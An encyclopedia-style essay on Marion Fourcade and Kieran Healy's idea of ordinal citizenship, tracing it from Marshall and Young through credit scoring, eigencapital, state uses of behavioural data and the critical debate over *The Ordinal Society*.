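# Fourcade and Healy on ordinal citizenship and the politics of algorithmic ranking

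## Citizenship, merit and credit scores before 2019

Ordinal citizenship is a form of social inclusion in which nearly everyone belongs to a society's main institutions, such as banks, schools and online services, but their position on some scale determines what they may do there and on what terms. Marion Fourcade, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the idea in a public lecture in 2019 and published it in *Ordinal citizenship* (2021). She developed much of the thinking behind it with Kieran Healy, a sociologist at Duke University. The idea rests on an older question about what happens to inequality once people who used to be outside an institution get in.

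### Marshall and Young on equal opportunity

T. H. Marshall, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, took up that question in lectures at Cambridge in February 1949. In *Citizenship and Social Class and other essays*, Marshall (1950) defined citizenship as a status that belongs to all full members of a community and makes them equal in rights and duties. He divided it into three parts and assigned each, with some overlap, to a century of English history. Civil rights (personal liberty, free speech, property, contract and access to the courts) took shape in the eighteenth century. Political rights, above all the vote, spread in the nineteenth. Social rights came in the twentieth, with state schools and social services, and they run from a minimum of economic security up to "the life of a civilised being" by the standards of the day. Later writers call this last part social citizenship.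 It reversed the principle of the Poor Law of 1834, under which people largely had to give up citizenship to receive public help. Paupers who entered the workhouse lost their personal liberty in practice and their vote by law.

Marshall did not expect social rights to make people equal in position, and schooling was his main example. The Education Act of 1944 promised every child a secondary education suited to age, ability and aptitude. In practice, teachers streamed children early, examiners tested them at about eleven and sent them to one of three types of school, and employers later asked for the certificates. Marshall wrote that equality of opportunity was in essence "the equal right to be recognised as unequal". He observed that abilities lie along a continuous scale, but tests divide it into a few groups, and people then ignore the differences within each group and exaggerate those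 between groups. The rank a pupil gets from school also has a legitimacy that inherited rank lacks, because it comes from an institution whose purpose is to give citizens their due. Marshall thought this a fair exchange for the end of hereditary privilege and saw "no reason to deplore" it.

Michael Young, another British sociologist, imagined the same system working perfectly. Young (1958), in *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, wrote in the voice of a complacent scholar of the 2030s, proud that Britain has matched power to measured talent and is ruled "by the cleverest people". Merit in this Britain is intelligence plus effort, a formula highlighted in Time's review, *Education Looking Backward Sourly*. The narrator explains that talent was once scattered at random across the classes but has since collected at the top. Labourers can no longer blame their position on their birth, as clever ones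 once could, and are officially responsible for it themselves. Dissent's review, *All Men Are Equal, But Some*, quoted Young's remark that equal opportunity had come to mean "equality of opportunity to be unequal". Marshall had written almost the same sentence, but he accepted the arrangement that Young was mocking. Many readers nevertheless took "meritocracy" as praise. Young (2001), in *Down with meritocracy*, complained that Tony Blair, then prime minister, was using it that way, and that nobody had heeded the book's warning, which ended with a popular revolt in 2033.

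### Access to credit in the United States

Marshall assumed that the state would supply whatever full membership required, but Americans also demanded one such good, credit, from private firms. Their governments had promoted credit since the 1790s as a source of opportunity, and by the 1920s reformers and unions were recommending it to ordinary families, but it went mostly to white men. Loan officers judged applicants in person, by appearance, conversation and local gossip. Many lenders practised redlining, refusing service to whole neighbourhoods, usually because of the residents' race. A married woman's credit commonly depended on her husband.

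According to the historian Louis Hyman, a person without credit in the mid-1960s could hardly count as "an affluent, responsible adult". Fourcade, who draws on Hyman, concludes that access to credit resembled a hard-won social right in many ways. Racial minorities fought usurious lenders, and feminist organisations fought women's financial dependence on their husbands. The legal argument that prevailed was for equal treatment. Congress banned racial discrimination in housing in 1968. In 1974 it barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, religion, national origin and age.

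Lenders now needed a way to tell applicants apart without considering who they were. Credit scoring provided one. Banks and shops report each customer's payments to a credit bureau. Statisticians search old files for patterns that tended to precede defaults. A formula then turns a new applicant's file into a score, which the lender compares with its cut-offs. The law forbids using certain personal facts as inputs, so the score reflects what the applicant has done with money in the past. In the 1970s federal agencies endorsed scoring as a neutral method that would reduce discrimination.

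In *Seeing like a market* (2017), Fourcade and Healy describe credit scoring as "in part" an unanticipated consequence of the campaign against discrimination. The qualification is fair, because lenders had begun to predict default statistically in the 1950s, before any of the anti-discrimination laws. The laws favoured a technique that lenders already had and had commercial reasons to want.

### Classification situations

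In *Classification Situations* (2013; 2017 reprint), Fourcade and Healy asked how scoring then affected inequality. They began with Max Weber's view that people form a class when their life chances have a common cause, which he found in the property, skills or services they can sell on the market. Most later research on class took this to be about jobs. Fourcade and Healy replied that lenders, insurers and universities also sort people, using the kind of formal procedures that existed almost only in state offices in Weber's day. A classification situation is a person's position in such a system of categories or scores, when that position affects their life chances.

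Some classifications determine who can get a loan and who can't. Others work inside the market, where nearly everyone gets some credit and the score determines how much, of what type and at what price. American lending moved from exclusion towards differential pricing. Banks used to avoid poor districts where they could not tell good risks from bad. Scores let them lend to risky customers at rates high enough to cover the expected losses. The Supreme Court removed another obstacle in 1978, when it ruled in the Marquette case that a state could not enforce its cap on interest rates against a national bank based in another state. Banks then moved to the states with the loosest caps.

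Between 1989 and 2007 the share of American households with a transaction account rose from 85% to 92%, and in the poorest fifth from 56% to 75%. From the late 1980s the gap between the interest rates that high and low scorers paid also widened greatly, on mortgages, car loans and consumer loans. Payday lenders, who advance small sums against the next pay cheque and require a bank account, had about 2,000 shops in 1996 and 23,600 in 2007, well above the number of McDonald's restaurants. Their annualised rates typically exceeded 400%. The growth of payday lending is only indirect evidence about scores, however. One payday customer in the interviews that Fourcade and Healy use defends these lenders because they do no credit checks, but people turn to them when a poor credit record, or the expectation of a refusal, keeps them from cheaper loans.

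Some people, mostly poor, remain outside altogether because they have no score, or one so low that it only keeps them out. Fourcade and Healy named them the Lumpenscoretariat, after Marx's Lumpenproletariat.

The article's boldest claim is that this sorting creates new inequality as well as passing on inequality from elsewhere. A plausible mechanism is that a person with a low score gets bad terms, which make default more likely, and a default lowers the score again. Economists cited in the article found that people who used payday loans and similar services later had higher rates of bankruptcy and foreclosure. But low scores are also associated with low income, little education and minority status, and most of the article's figures describe that overlap. Separating the effect of the score would require comparing people who are alike in those respects but have different scores. Fourcade and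 Healy hedge the claim themselves, writing that classification situations "may have become the engine of modern class situations".

### Judgment by kind, by quantity and by rank

Fourcade put the credit story in more general terms in her 2016 article "Ordinalization," published in *Sociological Theory*. She distinguished three ways of judging people and things, which the example of a loan applicant can illustrate. Nominal judgment goes by kind, such as whether the applicant is a woman or a foreigner. Cardinal judgment goes by quantity, such as the $9,000 she owes or the two payments she has missed. Ordinal judgment goes by relative position, such as her place in the bottom third of applicants. Ordinalization is the spread of ordinal judgment to more and more people and things. A credit file contains many quantities, but the score a bank computes from them matters mainly for where it falls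 among other people's scores.

For most of history, a person's rank depended on their kind. Nobles ranked above commoners and men above women, without any test of the individual. Liberal democracies have tried to separate the two, so that a difference of kind no longer implies a difference of worth. Fourcade argues that this effort has multiplied both kinds and ranks. People can now claim an identity without accepting a lower rank, so more identities emerge. Universities, employers and lenders still have to choose among applicants, and ranking them by individual performance seems fair once choosing by kind is not allowed.

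The argument holds only where someone rations a good or charges people different prices for it. A pension that pays every old person the same amount involves no ranking. France, like the United States, is a democracy that rejects discrimination by race and sex, but Fourcade and Healy count about 0.17 credit cards per adult there, against 5.2 in the United States. They also report that American-style scores are much less common in countries with strong welfare states. Where the state pays for health care and covers lost income, people depend less on a lender's opinion of them. The attack on judgment by kind therefore leads to scoring only where people must get what they need from sellers who can tell them apart.

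Ranking people by behaviour still reflects the old categories. Whether people pay on time depends on their wages and savings, whether a parent can help, and how lenders treated their family in the past, all of which differ between groups. A formula that doesn't use race can therefore produce a racial gap. Fourcade calls it phantom de-categorization when a category is removed from the paperwork but its inequalities return through the behavioural data. American lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than others.

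In an invented example, everyone in two groups of 100 people applies for a five-year loan of $20,000 and gets one. Borrowers above a cut-off score pay 6% a year, or about $3,200 in interest over the five years. Those below it pay 15%, or about $8,550. Seventy people in group A score above the cut-off, compared with 45 in group B.

| Invented example | Pay 6% | Pay 15% | Average interest per head |
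|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 30 | about $4,800 |
| Group B | 45 | 55 | about $6,140 |

Group B has 25 more people on the high rate, each paying about $5,350 extra. Averaged over all 100 members of the group, the extra cost is about $1,340 per person, although the formula doesn't use group membership. A regulator who counted only refusals would find no difference between the groups.

A lender could reply that low scorers default more often and that the higher rate covers the loss. It could add that redlining might have left everyone in group B without a loan. Both points may be true, but they do not show that the higher rate is fair if part of the extra risk comes from earlier exclusion or from the rate itself. The monthly payment is about $476 at the high rate and $387 at the low one, and the larger payment is harder to make in a bad month. Fourcade and a defender of scoring disagree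 about whether a price is fair because it predicts risk correctly.

### Scores as a form of capital

In *Seeing like a market*, Fourcade and Healy extended the argument from credit files to digital records of every kind. They wrote that organisations face a "data imperative". Managers collect all the data they can because professionals recommend it, other firms do it and technology allows it, often before anyone knows what the data are for. Analysts then use the records to score people as borrowers, customers, tenants or employees.

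Fourcade and Healy described the advantage that a person draws from scores and rankings as a form of capital. They drew on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who had argued that people hold other kinds of capital besides money, such as education and connections. They called this further kind übercapital or eigencapital, the second name alluding to the eigenvalues that analysts calculate when they reduce a mass of data to a few dimensions. Like other capital, it builds up over time and its owner can use it in more than one place. A good credit record helps with renting a flat or getting a job, and a secure home and a steady wage help to keep the record good. Reputation once reached little further than the people who knew you, but people with good scores can also use theirs with strangers.

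A score's value to its owner can differ from its value to a firm. Some companies pay high prices for lists of people with gambling problems, even though those people may have very low scores. Firms set up these systems to make money, so a ranking that looks like a measure of merit may measure how profitable a person is, and on what terms.

Even so, people tend to experience the result as a verdict on their character, because the record contains their behaviour, and behaviour looks like choice. If one borrower misses a payment through bad luck and another has a parent who pays the bill, the first looks unreliable on file and the second looks reliable. This is Young's meritocracy with repayment histories in place of intelligence tests. The systems are also cruder than the verdict suggests. Fourcade and Healy report that one of them had a credit card declined at a petrol station in a poor part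 of Oakland, and that the same card worked a few minutes later in Berkeley.

Fourcade and Healy cautioned that in 2017 eigencapital existed "mainly in potentia". There was no single score. Firms held separate parts of each person's record, commissioned scores for their own purposes, and often predicted badly. Credit reports had the widest use, since landlords, employers and insurers were already using them to judge people who had not asked for a loan.

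## The lecture and article "Ordinal Citizenship", 2019 to 2021

Fourcade delivered "Ordinal citizenship" in 2019 as the annual public lecture of the British Journal of Sociology, which printed it in 2021 with four commentaries and her reply. She argues that people who want to be full members of society increasingly make claims on banks and technology companies as well as the state. Once included, in her account, they acquire new duties, and new differences emerge among them. What each person may do then depends on their position on some scale.

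### Claims on banks and platforms

Campaigners, central banks and hedge funds all use "financial citizenship" to mean credit for people whom lenders used to turn away. Governments and technology companies talk about internet access in much the same way. By January 2020, at least seven countries, including Finland, India and Costa Rica, treated it as a basic social right. Facebook invoked a right to connect when it launched Free Basics, a basic internet service for developing countries. Such services feel like public utilities because they cost little and are hard to live without, but companies set the terms of use.

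The change of provider matters because a loan draws people further into the market, whereas a state pension protects them from it. By February 2020, 45 American states had put personal finance into their school standards. Fourcade observes that these lessons present careful borrowing as protection against the emergencies for which Marshall wanted public insurance. Lenders can also treat a steady welfare payment as security for a loan. Consumer finance expanded rapidly in Latin America, South Africa and India after governments there introduced cash benefits.

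Yasemin Soysal, a sociologist then at the University of Essex, thought this account gave too much weight to money and machines. In *Institutional underpinnings, global reach, and the future of ordinal citizenship* (2021), she traced the new claims to the human rights treaties, courts and universities of the period after 1945. These institutions spread the idea of a person who holds rights regardless of nation, race or sex and who acts on their own behalf. She cited her survey of 8,500 students in China, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom as evidence that the idea has spread. About 80% in each country described themselves as achievement-oriented, independent-minded and creative. The survey shows that students in very different countries see themselves in similar ways, but it can't establish that human rights law is the cause.

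In *The unbearable rightness of being ranked*, Fourcade (2021) accepted most of this. She agreed that the rights-bearing individual was a precondition of ordinal citizenship, and that citizenship still rests mainly on law and the state. She argued that digital records make this individual visible to institutions, which can then act on what they see.

Shamus Khan, another sociologist, defended markets in *States against citizens* (Khan 2021). He argued that states have often excluded people themselves, and that a business that wants customers may welcome people whom officials persecute. His example was the Stonewall Inn, the New York gay bar where a police raid set off riots in 1969. Fourcade agreed that markets have sometimes offered marginal groups an escape, but wrote that such inclusion "never comes cheap". The Mafia blackmailed famous gay men, and loan sharks charged Black borrowers heavily.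 She added that markets do more damage by routinely excluding people who cannot pay than through such abuses, and that the freedoms they offer are worth more to people whose basic needs the state has met.

Her answer deals well with poverty but less well with persecution, because a hostile government can withhold a public benefit, as Khan worried. Their views are still fairly close, since Khan's subtitle describes the value of market citizenship as "(limited)".

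### Duties, differences and scales

Rights usually come with duties. Children have to attend school and unemployed people have to look for work. In finance and digital services the main duty is to supply data, by opening accounts, logging in often and accepting surveillance. People who depend on public services have to disclose the most, because officials ask for intrusive information before they pay and keep checking afterwards.

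Fourcade also holds that any process that makes people more equal "always" prompts efforts to tell them apart again. She takes the idea from the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that groups differentiate internally as they grow. Universal suffrage fits this claim poorly, because it did not lead governments to weight each vote by the voter's performance. The claim fits schools, lenders and platforms better, because they can gain from distinguishing among the people they admit.

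Three cases show how a scale can set the terms of membership. Australian welfare recipients who don't complete required activities receive demerit points, which put them at risk of temporarily losing their payments. TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, favours workers who complete many tasks over those who do a few well. Credit card companies prefer customers with long credit histories who borrow often and in several forms, so someone who seldom uses a card may have a low score even if they manage their money carefully.

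The Australian scheme is hardly a ranking by Fourcade's distinction between quantity and rank. It counts faults, so every claimant could in principle stay at zero, and one person's points do not push anyone else down. On TaskRabbit, a worker can move up only if another moves down. The term "ordinal citizenship" covers both arrangements, so it is broader than it sounds. The difference matters for reform because a government can make a threshold easier for everyone to meet, but it can't put everyone at the top of a list.

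Soysal asked whether these scales create new social divisions or only reinforce existing ones, and found the article unclear. Fourcade had written that they do some of both, and her reply to the commentaries did not take the question further. Her cases suggest how one might tell the difference. The cautious card user may be prosperous and well educated, in which case a low score does not follow existing class divisions. Australian claimants were already short of money, so demerit points mostly divide already disadvantaged people. She gives no figures for how many people are in either position. Soysal thought researchers would need new measures, covering life both online and offline, to find out.

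### Three objections to ranking

Fourcade objects that phantom de-categorization, the return of group inequality through behavioural data, affects digital scoring in general, as it did credit scores. She adds that this inequality is harder to fight. People whom an employer rejects because of their race know what they have in common, but those whom a formula places in the same risk band do not know who the others are and may share nothing else.

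Legal recourse has also narrowed in the United States, where a final rule from the federal consumer finance regulator took effect on 21 July 2026. According to PRIA, a service that tracks federal regulations, the rule bars borrowers from bringing disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Even when a score is accurate, ranking also turns position into a measure of moral worth, as Young had complained of intelligence tests. A queue shows people whose needs come first, and credit rankings evoke old feelings about debt and guilt.

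The remaining objection is that many scores don't measure merit. Fourcade borrows the distinction between merit and value from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). Merit is what people deserve for their effort and intentions, and value is what the result is worth to others. If two chemists work equally hard for ten years and only one finds a useful drug, their merit may be equal, but the value of their work is not. Hayek thought that a free society should pay for value and that nobody should confuse the payment with a reward for merit.

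Firms that score people are calculating how valuable each person is to the firm. That is why there are thousands of credit scores, each built for a particular commercial purpose, whereas measuring a borrower's honesty would presumably take only one. The clearest example is the cautious card user, who is prudent by everyday standards but brings a lender little income. A person's score can also rise or fall simply because a company has changed its formula. Yet people talk publicly about scores in terms of responsibility and trust, so those who are rated as less valuable to a firm conclude that they have failed on merit.

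Fourcade concedes that merit and value sometimes coincide. Someone who repays a loan on time keeps a promise and makes money for the bank. A lender could also escape the objection by presenting the score as only a price, but would still have to answer the complaint about group inequality, which applies whatever the score is called.

### Rules that people cannot see

Marshall's schoolchildren knew they were sitting an examination, whereas people scored digitally constantly hear that they should improve themselves but often can't find out how. In countries where few people have credit files, lenders look for other signs of reliability. Fourcade mentions CreditVidya, an Indian company that used browsing history, among other data, to score people with no repayment history. When a programme searches thousands of such details for patterns, even its designers may be unable to explain a particular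 result.

The instructions that do reach people can be odd. An insurer may want a customer to wear a step counter, and a good credit record requires borrowing quite a lot, though responsibly. The rules also change, sometimes to stop people from gaming them. Such changes respond to what economists call Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Firms can make manipulation harder by hiding their formulas, but honest customers then have to guess how to meet them.

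In an endnote Fourcade goes further, writing that if the systems had ever been about merit, their rules would be clear and people could follow them. This conclusion is too strong, because examiners keep their questions secret in order to test merit, and a firm might keep its rules secret for a similar reason. Because the rules are secret, people cannot check whether a score measures merit, which is a serious problem by itself.

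The degree of secrecy varies too. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and the main factors in standard credit scores are public. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people rights to information about automated decisions. Soysal points out that such rights also make individuals responsible for protecting themselves. She adds that people who opt out of being ranked also lose status and access.

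### Scores in the hands of the state

Fourcade gives three cases in which data about behaviour affect what a state grants or protects: the American "public charge" rule, Chinese social credit and the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA). She needs them because "citizenship" would be a loose metaphor if scores affected only loans and odd jobs. All three cases need correcting or updating.

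American immigration law allows officials to refuse permanent residence, the "green card", to people likely to become a public charge, meaning dependent on public support. On 24 February 2020 the Department of Homeland Security began applying a rule that made credit reports and scores part of this judgment. Officials reasoned that people with low scores were at risk of needing public help later. They considered credit reports alongside other factors, such as age, health, income and education. Fourcade wrote that the rule also covered applications for citizenship, but the public charge test applies to people seeking a visa or permanent residence.

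President Biden's administration reversed the rule and in December 2022 brought in its own, which limited the public benefits that officers could count against an applicant. President Trump's second administration proposed to rescind the Biden rule in the Department of Homeland Security's *Public Charge Ground of Inadmissibility* (2025). The law firm Mintz (2026) reported that the department published the final version on 20 July 2026, to take effect on 18 September. Marcelo (2026) reported in *States, cities sue over Trump rule seeking to deny green cards* that New York and 21 other states sued four days before the rule was due to take effect, and that a group of cities brought a separate case.

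The 2026 rule relies mainly on officers' judgment. In *US Citizenship and Immigration Services Rescinds 2022 Public Charge Regulation*, USCIS says that officers will assess "all pertinent facts on a case-by-case basis". The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families objects in *Trump Administration Issues Final Public Charge Rule And Ignores Public Comments* (2026) that this gives officers almost unlimited discretion. They could still consider a credit report, but they would be more like the old loan officer than a lender with a formula. Immigrants still have to show that they will support themselves, whether or not officers consult a credit score.

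Fourcade wrote that the Chinese government planned a "social credit score" for every citizen, which would affect access to things like transport, foreign travel and schools. Many Western journalists reported the same, but China never had a single score of this kind, and the government's plan for 2014 to 2020 did not call for one. The plan called for records of whether people, companies and public bodies met their legal and financial obligations, with rewards and penalties attached.

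China's social credit system was a patchwork, much of which Fourcade herself describes. Agencies kept blacklists of offenders and "red lists" of people with good records. The best-known blacklist names people who have not complied with a court judgment, and it can stop them from buying plane tickets. Some cities ran their own points schemes. A civil servant in one of them, Rongcheng, told a German reporter, "We want to civilize people." Companies ran separate commercial scores, and Soysal cites a 2019 press report that two of the largest, Alibaba and Tencent, were refusing to share their loan data with a government-backed credit bureau. At the end of 2020 the central government told agencies that blacklists and penalties needed a basis in law. In 2025 national policy still relied on records and lists.

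These facts weaken the case as an example of ranking, because a person is either on a court's blacklist or not, and the list doesn't rank them against other citizens. The case is still good evidence for the narrower claim that a government can make ordinary freedoms such as travel depend on a record of conduct.

The NSA example concerns documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Fourcade wrote that the agency could treat internet users as foreigners, and so spy on them legally, if their inferred foreignness "fell below 50%". This reverses the threshold in her source, Cheney-Lippold's *Jus Algoritmi* (2016), which is at least 51% confidence that the user is foreign. Signs of foreignness included contact with a foreigner, a place in a foreigner's address book, and the language of a person's messages. Since the agency might only have inferred that the other person was foreign, one uncertain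 inference could support another.

It is also doubtful that an algorithm made the decision. Cheney-Lippold took the 51% figure from a Washington Post report and acknowledged that the exact process was unknown, so a human analyst might have made the estimate. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that under the main legal authority for the surveillance, an analyst had to check several sources, weigh all the circumstances and resolve any conflicting evidence. Two senior analysts then reviewed the request. The board's chairman denied that a 51% probability was enough.

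An American could still lose protection by mistake. The agency then had to stop collecting and, with limited exceptions, delete what it had gathered, but the person would probably never find out. The harm comes from a wrong guess about whether someone is a citizen or a foreigner, which doesn't require ranking users by foreignness. In Fourcade's terms, this guess is a nominal judgment, one about kind, that relies on behavioural data.

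### Joppke on neoliberal citizenship

Christian Joppke, a sociologist at the University of Bern, offered another explanation for cases like the public charge rule. In *From Liberal to Neoliberal Citizenship* (2021), he argued that scoring is part of a larger change in which both benefits and citizenship itself depend on individual merit and performance. He drew on the Victorian jurist Henry Maine, who had described progress as a movement from status to contract, from positions people are born into to agreements they make. Marshall's social rights reversed this movement, because members received them by virtue of their status. In Joppke's view, neoliberal citizenship reverses the direction again, so that people must once more offer something in return.

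In the article *Earned Citizenship*, Joppke (2021) found the same trend across Western Europe, North America and Australia. Citizenship there has become harder to get and easier to lose, and governments treat it as a privilege for the deserving. He connected this with nationalism as well as markets. In *The Double Erosion of Liberal Citizenship*, Joppke (2025) extended the argument using recent reforms in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland.

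Fourcade agreed with Joppke that merit increasingly depends on market worth, and that several countries ask would-be citizens for valuable skills, investments or high fees. They disagreed about the causes. Joppke gave more weight to the international openness of modern societies than to digital technology, while Fourcade replied that digital systems are one of the main channels through which global forces work. She also described ranking as a form that can serve many ideologies, not just neoliberalism.

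The cases support her on the last point, since they show that scores can serve purposes other than the market's. Rongcheng's officials gave out points to produce obedient citizens, with no obvious commitment to free markets. Canada began to score would-be immigrants on economic and demographic criteria as part of an effort to end racial discrimination. But Canada's points system dates from 1967, long before the data systems that Fourcade describes, so it is also evidence against digital technology being the cause. The 2026 public charge rule supports Joppke. It keeps the demand that immigrants prove their economic worth but relies on an officer's discretion to enforce it, so earned citizenship evidently does not require scores.

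If Joppke is right, restricting the use of scores would leave the demand for merit in place, and officials would find other ways to test it. Fourcade puts her "faint hope" in universal policies and public goods, which people receive as members, whatever they have achieved. Such policies would also meet part of Joppke's concern, since they remove the test along with the score, at least for people the state already counts as members.

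## The Ordinal Society and the dispute over its reach, 2024 to 2026

Fourcade's article was about the terms on which people belong to a society. In *The Ordinal Society*, Fourcade and Healy (2024) widened the argument to markets, government and everyday life. They argue that much of who gets what now depends on measurement, and that the apparent power of the methods makes the results seem right. They call this "rationalized stratification" and think it occurs even when the data are bad. People with good ratings get convenient services and tend to feel that they deserve them, while those with poor ratings get harsher treatment and the suggestion that they have earned it.

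The article had presented supplying data mainly as a duty. The book adds that people often supply it gladly, because digital services are useful and enjoyable. Fourcade and Healy compare the exchange to the gifts that the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss studied, which oblige the recipient to give something in return. A runner who accepts a free training programme, for example, gives the company a record of every run. Once web companies had made advertising their main source of income, such records were worth money, and investors funded more free services to collect them.

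### Precise measures of imprecise ideals

In the book's last chapter, "Ordinal Citizenship", which shares its title with the lecture, Fourcade and Healy write that inclusion now depends on the "universal and precise measurement of imprecise ideals", namely equality, personal merit and social value. People who share these ideals disagree about what they require. One may think equality requires similar incomes, another only similar chances. Scoring replaces this disagreement with a procedure. It applies one method to everyone, which looks like equality, goes by what people have done, which looks like merit, and produces a figure that a firm can use to set a price, which looks like a measure of their value. Genicot (2024), in *Classer, évaluer, hiérarchiser*, observed that such ratings are hard to contest because they seem both accurate and just.

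Inequality between groups still persists. The article had called this phantom de-categorization, and the book explains why collecting more data doesn't remove it. Each further detail about a borrower slightly improves the prediction but also carries some trace of old inequalities, so a lender who adds more details gradually rebuilds "the ground truth of social structure." Researchers who compare groups often adjust for measured differences such as income and education, and call the remaining gap a residual. Fourcade and Healy interpret that residual as a measure of advantages and disadvantages accumulated over a very long time.

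This is why Fourcade and Healy reject two popular remedies, as Bonnamy (2025) explains in *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, The Ordinal Society*. The first, teaching people how to raise their scores, may help some of them, but it treats low wages or a lack of family savings as bad habits. It also can't help everyone when, for example, a landlord accepts only the best third of applicants. The second is to correct an algorithm's mistakes, but a formula without mistakes will still record that one borrower missed payments and another did not. The sociologist Rogers Brubaker made the same point in Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues (2025), *Comment and Reply*, where he argued that even a perfectly impartial system would not reduce the degree of inequality.

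These remedies can't remove the inequality, but they may still reduce it. A lender that stops counting old unpaid bills will accept some people it used to refuse. Coaching can help many people qualify when everyone who reaches a fixed score is accepted.

Anti-discrimination law has a similar weakness. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in Jotwell's *Bringing Society Back In*, argued that the law developed to protect people from being treated as members of a group rather than as individuals. It fits badly with systems that assess everyone individually and still reproduce the old gaps between groups.

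### Eigencapital

In 2017 Fourcade and Healy used the term übercapital for the advantage a person gains from how data systems measure and place them. The book calls it eigencapital and describes it more fully, as a position across many systems at once. Google's PageRank, which relies on the mathematics that gave eigencapital its name, ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Many rating systems treat people similarly, giving a good opinion more weight when it comes from someone with a good rating.

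In 2025, Fourcade and Healy cited a case that shows how such a rating can become useful elsewhere. Eight leading American colleges had announced that they would look at applicants' records on Schoolhouse.world, a tutoring site where students score one another's civility in debates on controversial topics. High marks from other teenagers may now help an applicant get into college.

### New inequalities and old ones

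In 2025 the journal *Socio-Economic Review* published three essays on the book and a reply. Chorev (2025), in *The digitalizing process*, objected that Fourcade and Healy waver between claiming that the ordinal society is new, in which case it should create new divisions, and claiming that the problem with it is that it reproduces or magnifies old ones. She preferred their 2013 article on classification situations, which showed that lenders had begun to accept people they once refused and then charged them more. In her view, Fourcade and Healy dwell on discrimination in the book without asking whether and how it persists after people have been let in.

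The claims are compatible in principle, because a score can disadvantage a group that was already poor and also divide its members from one another. Fourcade and Healy (2025) make a similar point in *Keeping score*, where they write that modern statistics finds groupings that cut across the familiar ones. But they don't estimate how much of the inequality is new, so Chorev's objection, which Soysal raised in 2021, still stands.

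Chorev also doubted that anyone has a reason to build one total ranking of everybody. A credit card company and a university want to know different things about a person, so they would presumably prefer different measures. Fourcade and Healy answered that they had never predicted a single ranking. The United States has many competing credit scores and China has several social credit schemes, and each score's value depends on who uses it. They said a credit score represents eigencapital about as poorly as a single diploma represents cultural capital, Bourdieu's term for the advantages of education and taste.

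That rules out the single number, which the book itself had said did not exist. The misreading was easy to make, since Bonnamy also took eigencapital to be a composite score. But if a person's standing differs from one institution to the next, anyone who calls it a form of capital must first show that an advantage at one institution carries over to others.

Chorev suggested studying when an influencer's popularity turns into money and what makes someone popular online. Bourdieu had asked how people convert one kind of capital into another, as when the newly rich send their children to elite schools. Fourcade and Healy agreed with Chorev, adding that online influence should be easier to convert because it is already expressed as a number. Researchers could look for something like exchange rates, but neither side offers one.

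Conversion can also run the other way. In *Every Relevant Detail*, a review for the *Michigan Law Review*, Viljoen (2025) points out that dating apps rank users by desirability and then sell subscriptions that let people make up for a low rank with money.

### Why insurers still charge by age and sex

In *Unbundling the ordinal society*, Krippner (2025) thought the book overlooks areas where scoring has made little progress. Car insurers advertise devices that record how a driver brakes and corners, and health insurers offer to track their customers' steps and sleep. But insurers still set prices largely by group, using categories such as age, gender and marital status. They have found it hard to combine behavioural scores with these groups, and are attached to the groups for cultural as well as technical reasons.

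Krippner would therefore treat ranking as one process among several. She preferred the general description "unbundling", the book's word for how firms use data to split up things they used to sell whole. For instance, a customer may own a vacuum cleaner but have to subscribe and supply data to use all its functions.

Fourcade and Healy replied that by "pervasive" they meant that scoring is increasingly the first and most legitimate choice of firms and governments, not that it had replaced everything else. They attributed the insurance case to laws that let insurers keep their old categories, which weakens the incentive to change, and said that the industry was catching up fast. They also argued that a set of categories with prices attached does not differ fundamentally from a set of individual scores.

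That last point is partly right. A hypothetical car insurer charges $600 a year, plus $100 for men and $400 for drivers under 25. It could express the same prices as a score, with each point worth $100.

| Invented example | Points | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 or over | 0 | $600 |
| Man, 25 or over | 1 | $700 |
| Woman under 25 | 4 | $1,000 |
| Man under 25 | 5 | $1,100 |

If the insurer adds four points for hard braking, a woman of 50 who brakes hard pays $1,000, the same as a careful woman of 22. The older driver can lower her premium by driving differently, but the younger one has to wait until she is older. The book's ideal citizen is judged individually, by conduct, whereas an insurer that charges by age and sex ranks its customers as members of groups. The insurance case is therefore compatible with the claim that ranking is everywhere, but it counts against the claim that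 ranking is now based on individual behaviour.

Brubaker objected on other grounds to equating scores with categories. He sees scoring as an alternative to classification because it grades people by what they do rather than sorting them by what they are. Standard American credit scores run from 300 to 850, and each lender chooses its own cut-offs. Fannie Mae, a large American mortgage company, uses six minimums between 620 and 720 for one type of loan. People who fall just below one of these minimums don't become a lasting social group.

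Fourcade and Healy (2017) had already argued in *Categories All the Way Down* that people repeatedly use measures to create categories, and they returned to the subject in *The Duality of Categories and Attributes* (2025). Their example in *Keeping score* is the IQ test, which produces a class of "gifted" children. Companies now also use data to predict whether someone is male or female, and a government's algorithm might label an immigrant a security risk based on their messages. These cases show that scores have not replaced categories. They don't refute Brubaker, because some cut-offs create labels that stay with people, while others matter only until a borrower tries another bank.

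Other reviewers partly supported Krippner. Genicot complained that the book treats very different ratings alike, such as credit scores, which predict behaviour from statistics, and passengers' ratings of taxi drivers, which express opinions. Viljoen noted that Tesla can use the same driving records to price a driver's insurance and to train self-driving software, and only the first use depends on the driver's position relative to others. Fourcade and Healy replied that ranking still comes first because firms divide people up in order to rank them. But the Tesla case shows that firms also collect such data for other reasons, so the reply does not refute Krippner's proposal.

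### Latin America and South Africa

Pardo-Guerra (2025), in *Varieties of ordinal societies*, asked where the ordinal society is. He proposed comparing people of similar standing, such as the middle classes of Buenos Aires and Atlanta. About 61% of people in Mexico and 66% in Brazil use smartphones, both countries use Facebook more per head than the United States does, and credit scores matter there too. But he doubted that scores shape middle-class life there as much as in the United States. As evidence, he mentioned that Mexico, Brazil, Chile and Argentina had no direct equivalent of Credit Karma, a service that helps people track and manage their credit. This is weak evidence, because a bank can rank customers who never look at their scores.

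Fourcade and Healy conceded most of this. Their two main cases were the United States and China, and they accepted that targeted advertising is probably less intense in poorer countries. They added that governments in many of those countries are adopting new systems for paying benefits directly, which could introduce scoring in another way. They declined to predict how exposed different groups would be. The objection therefore remains open until someone does the research in each country.

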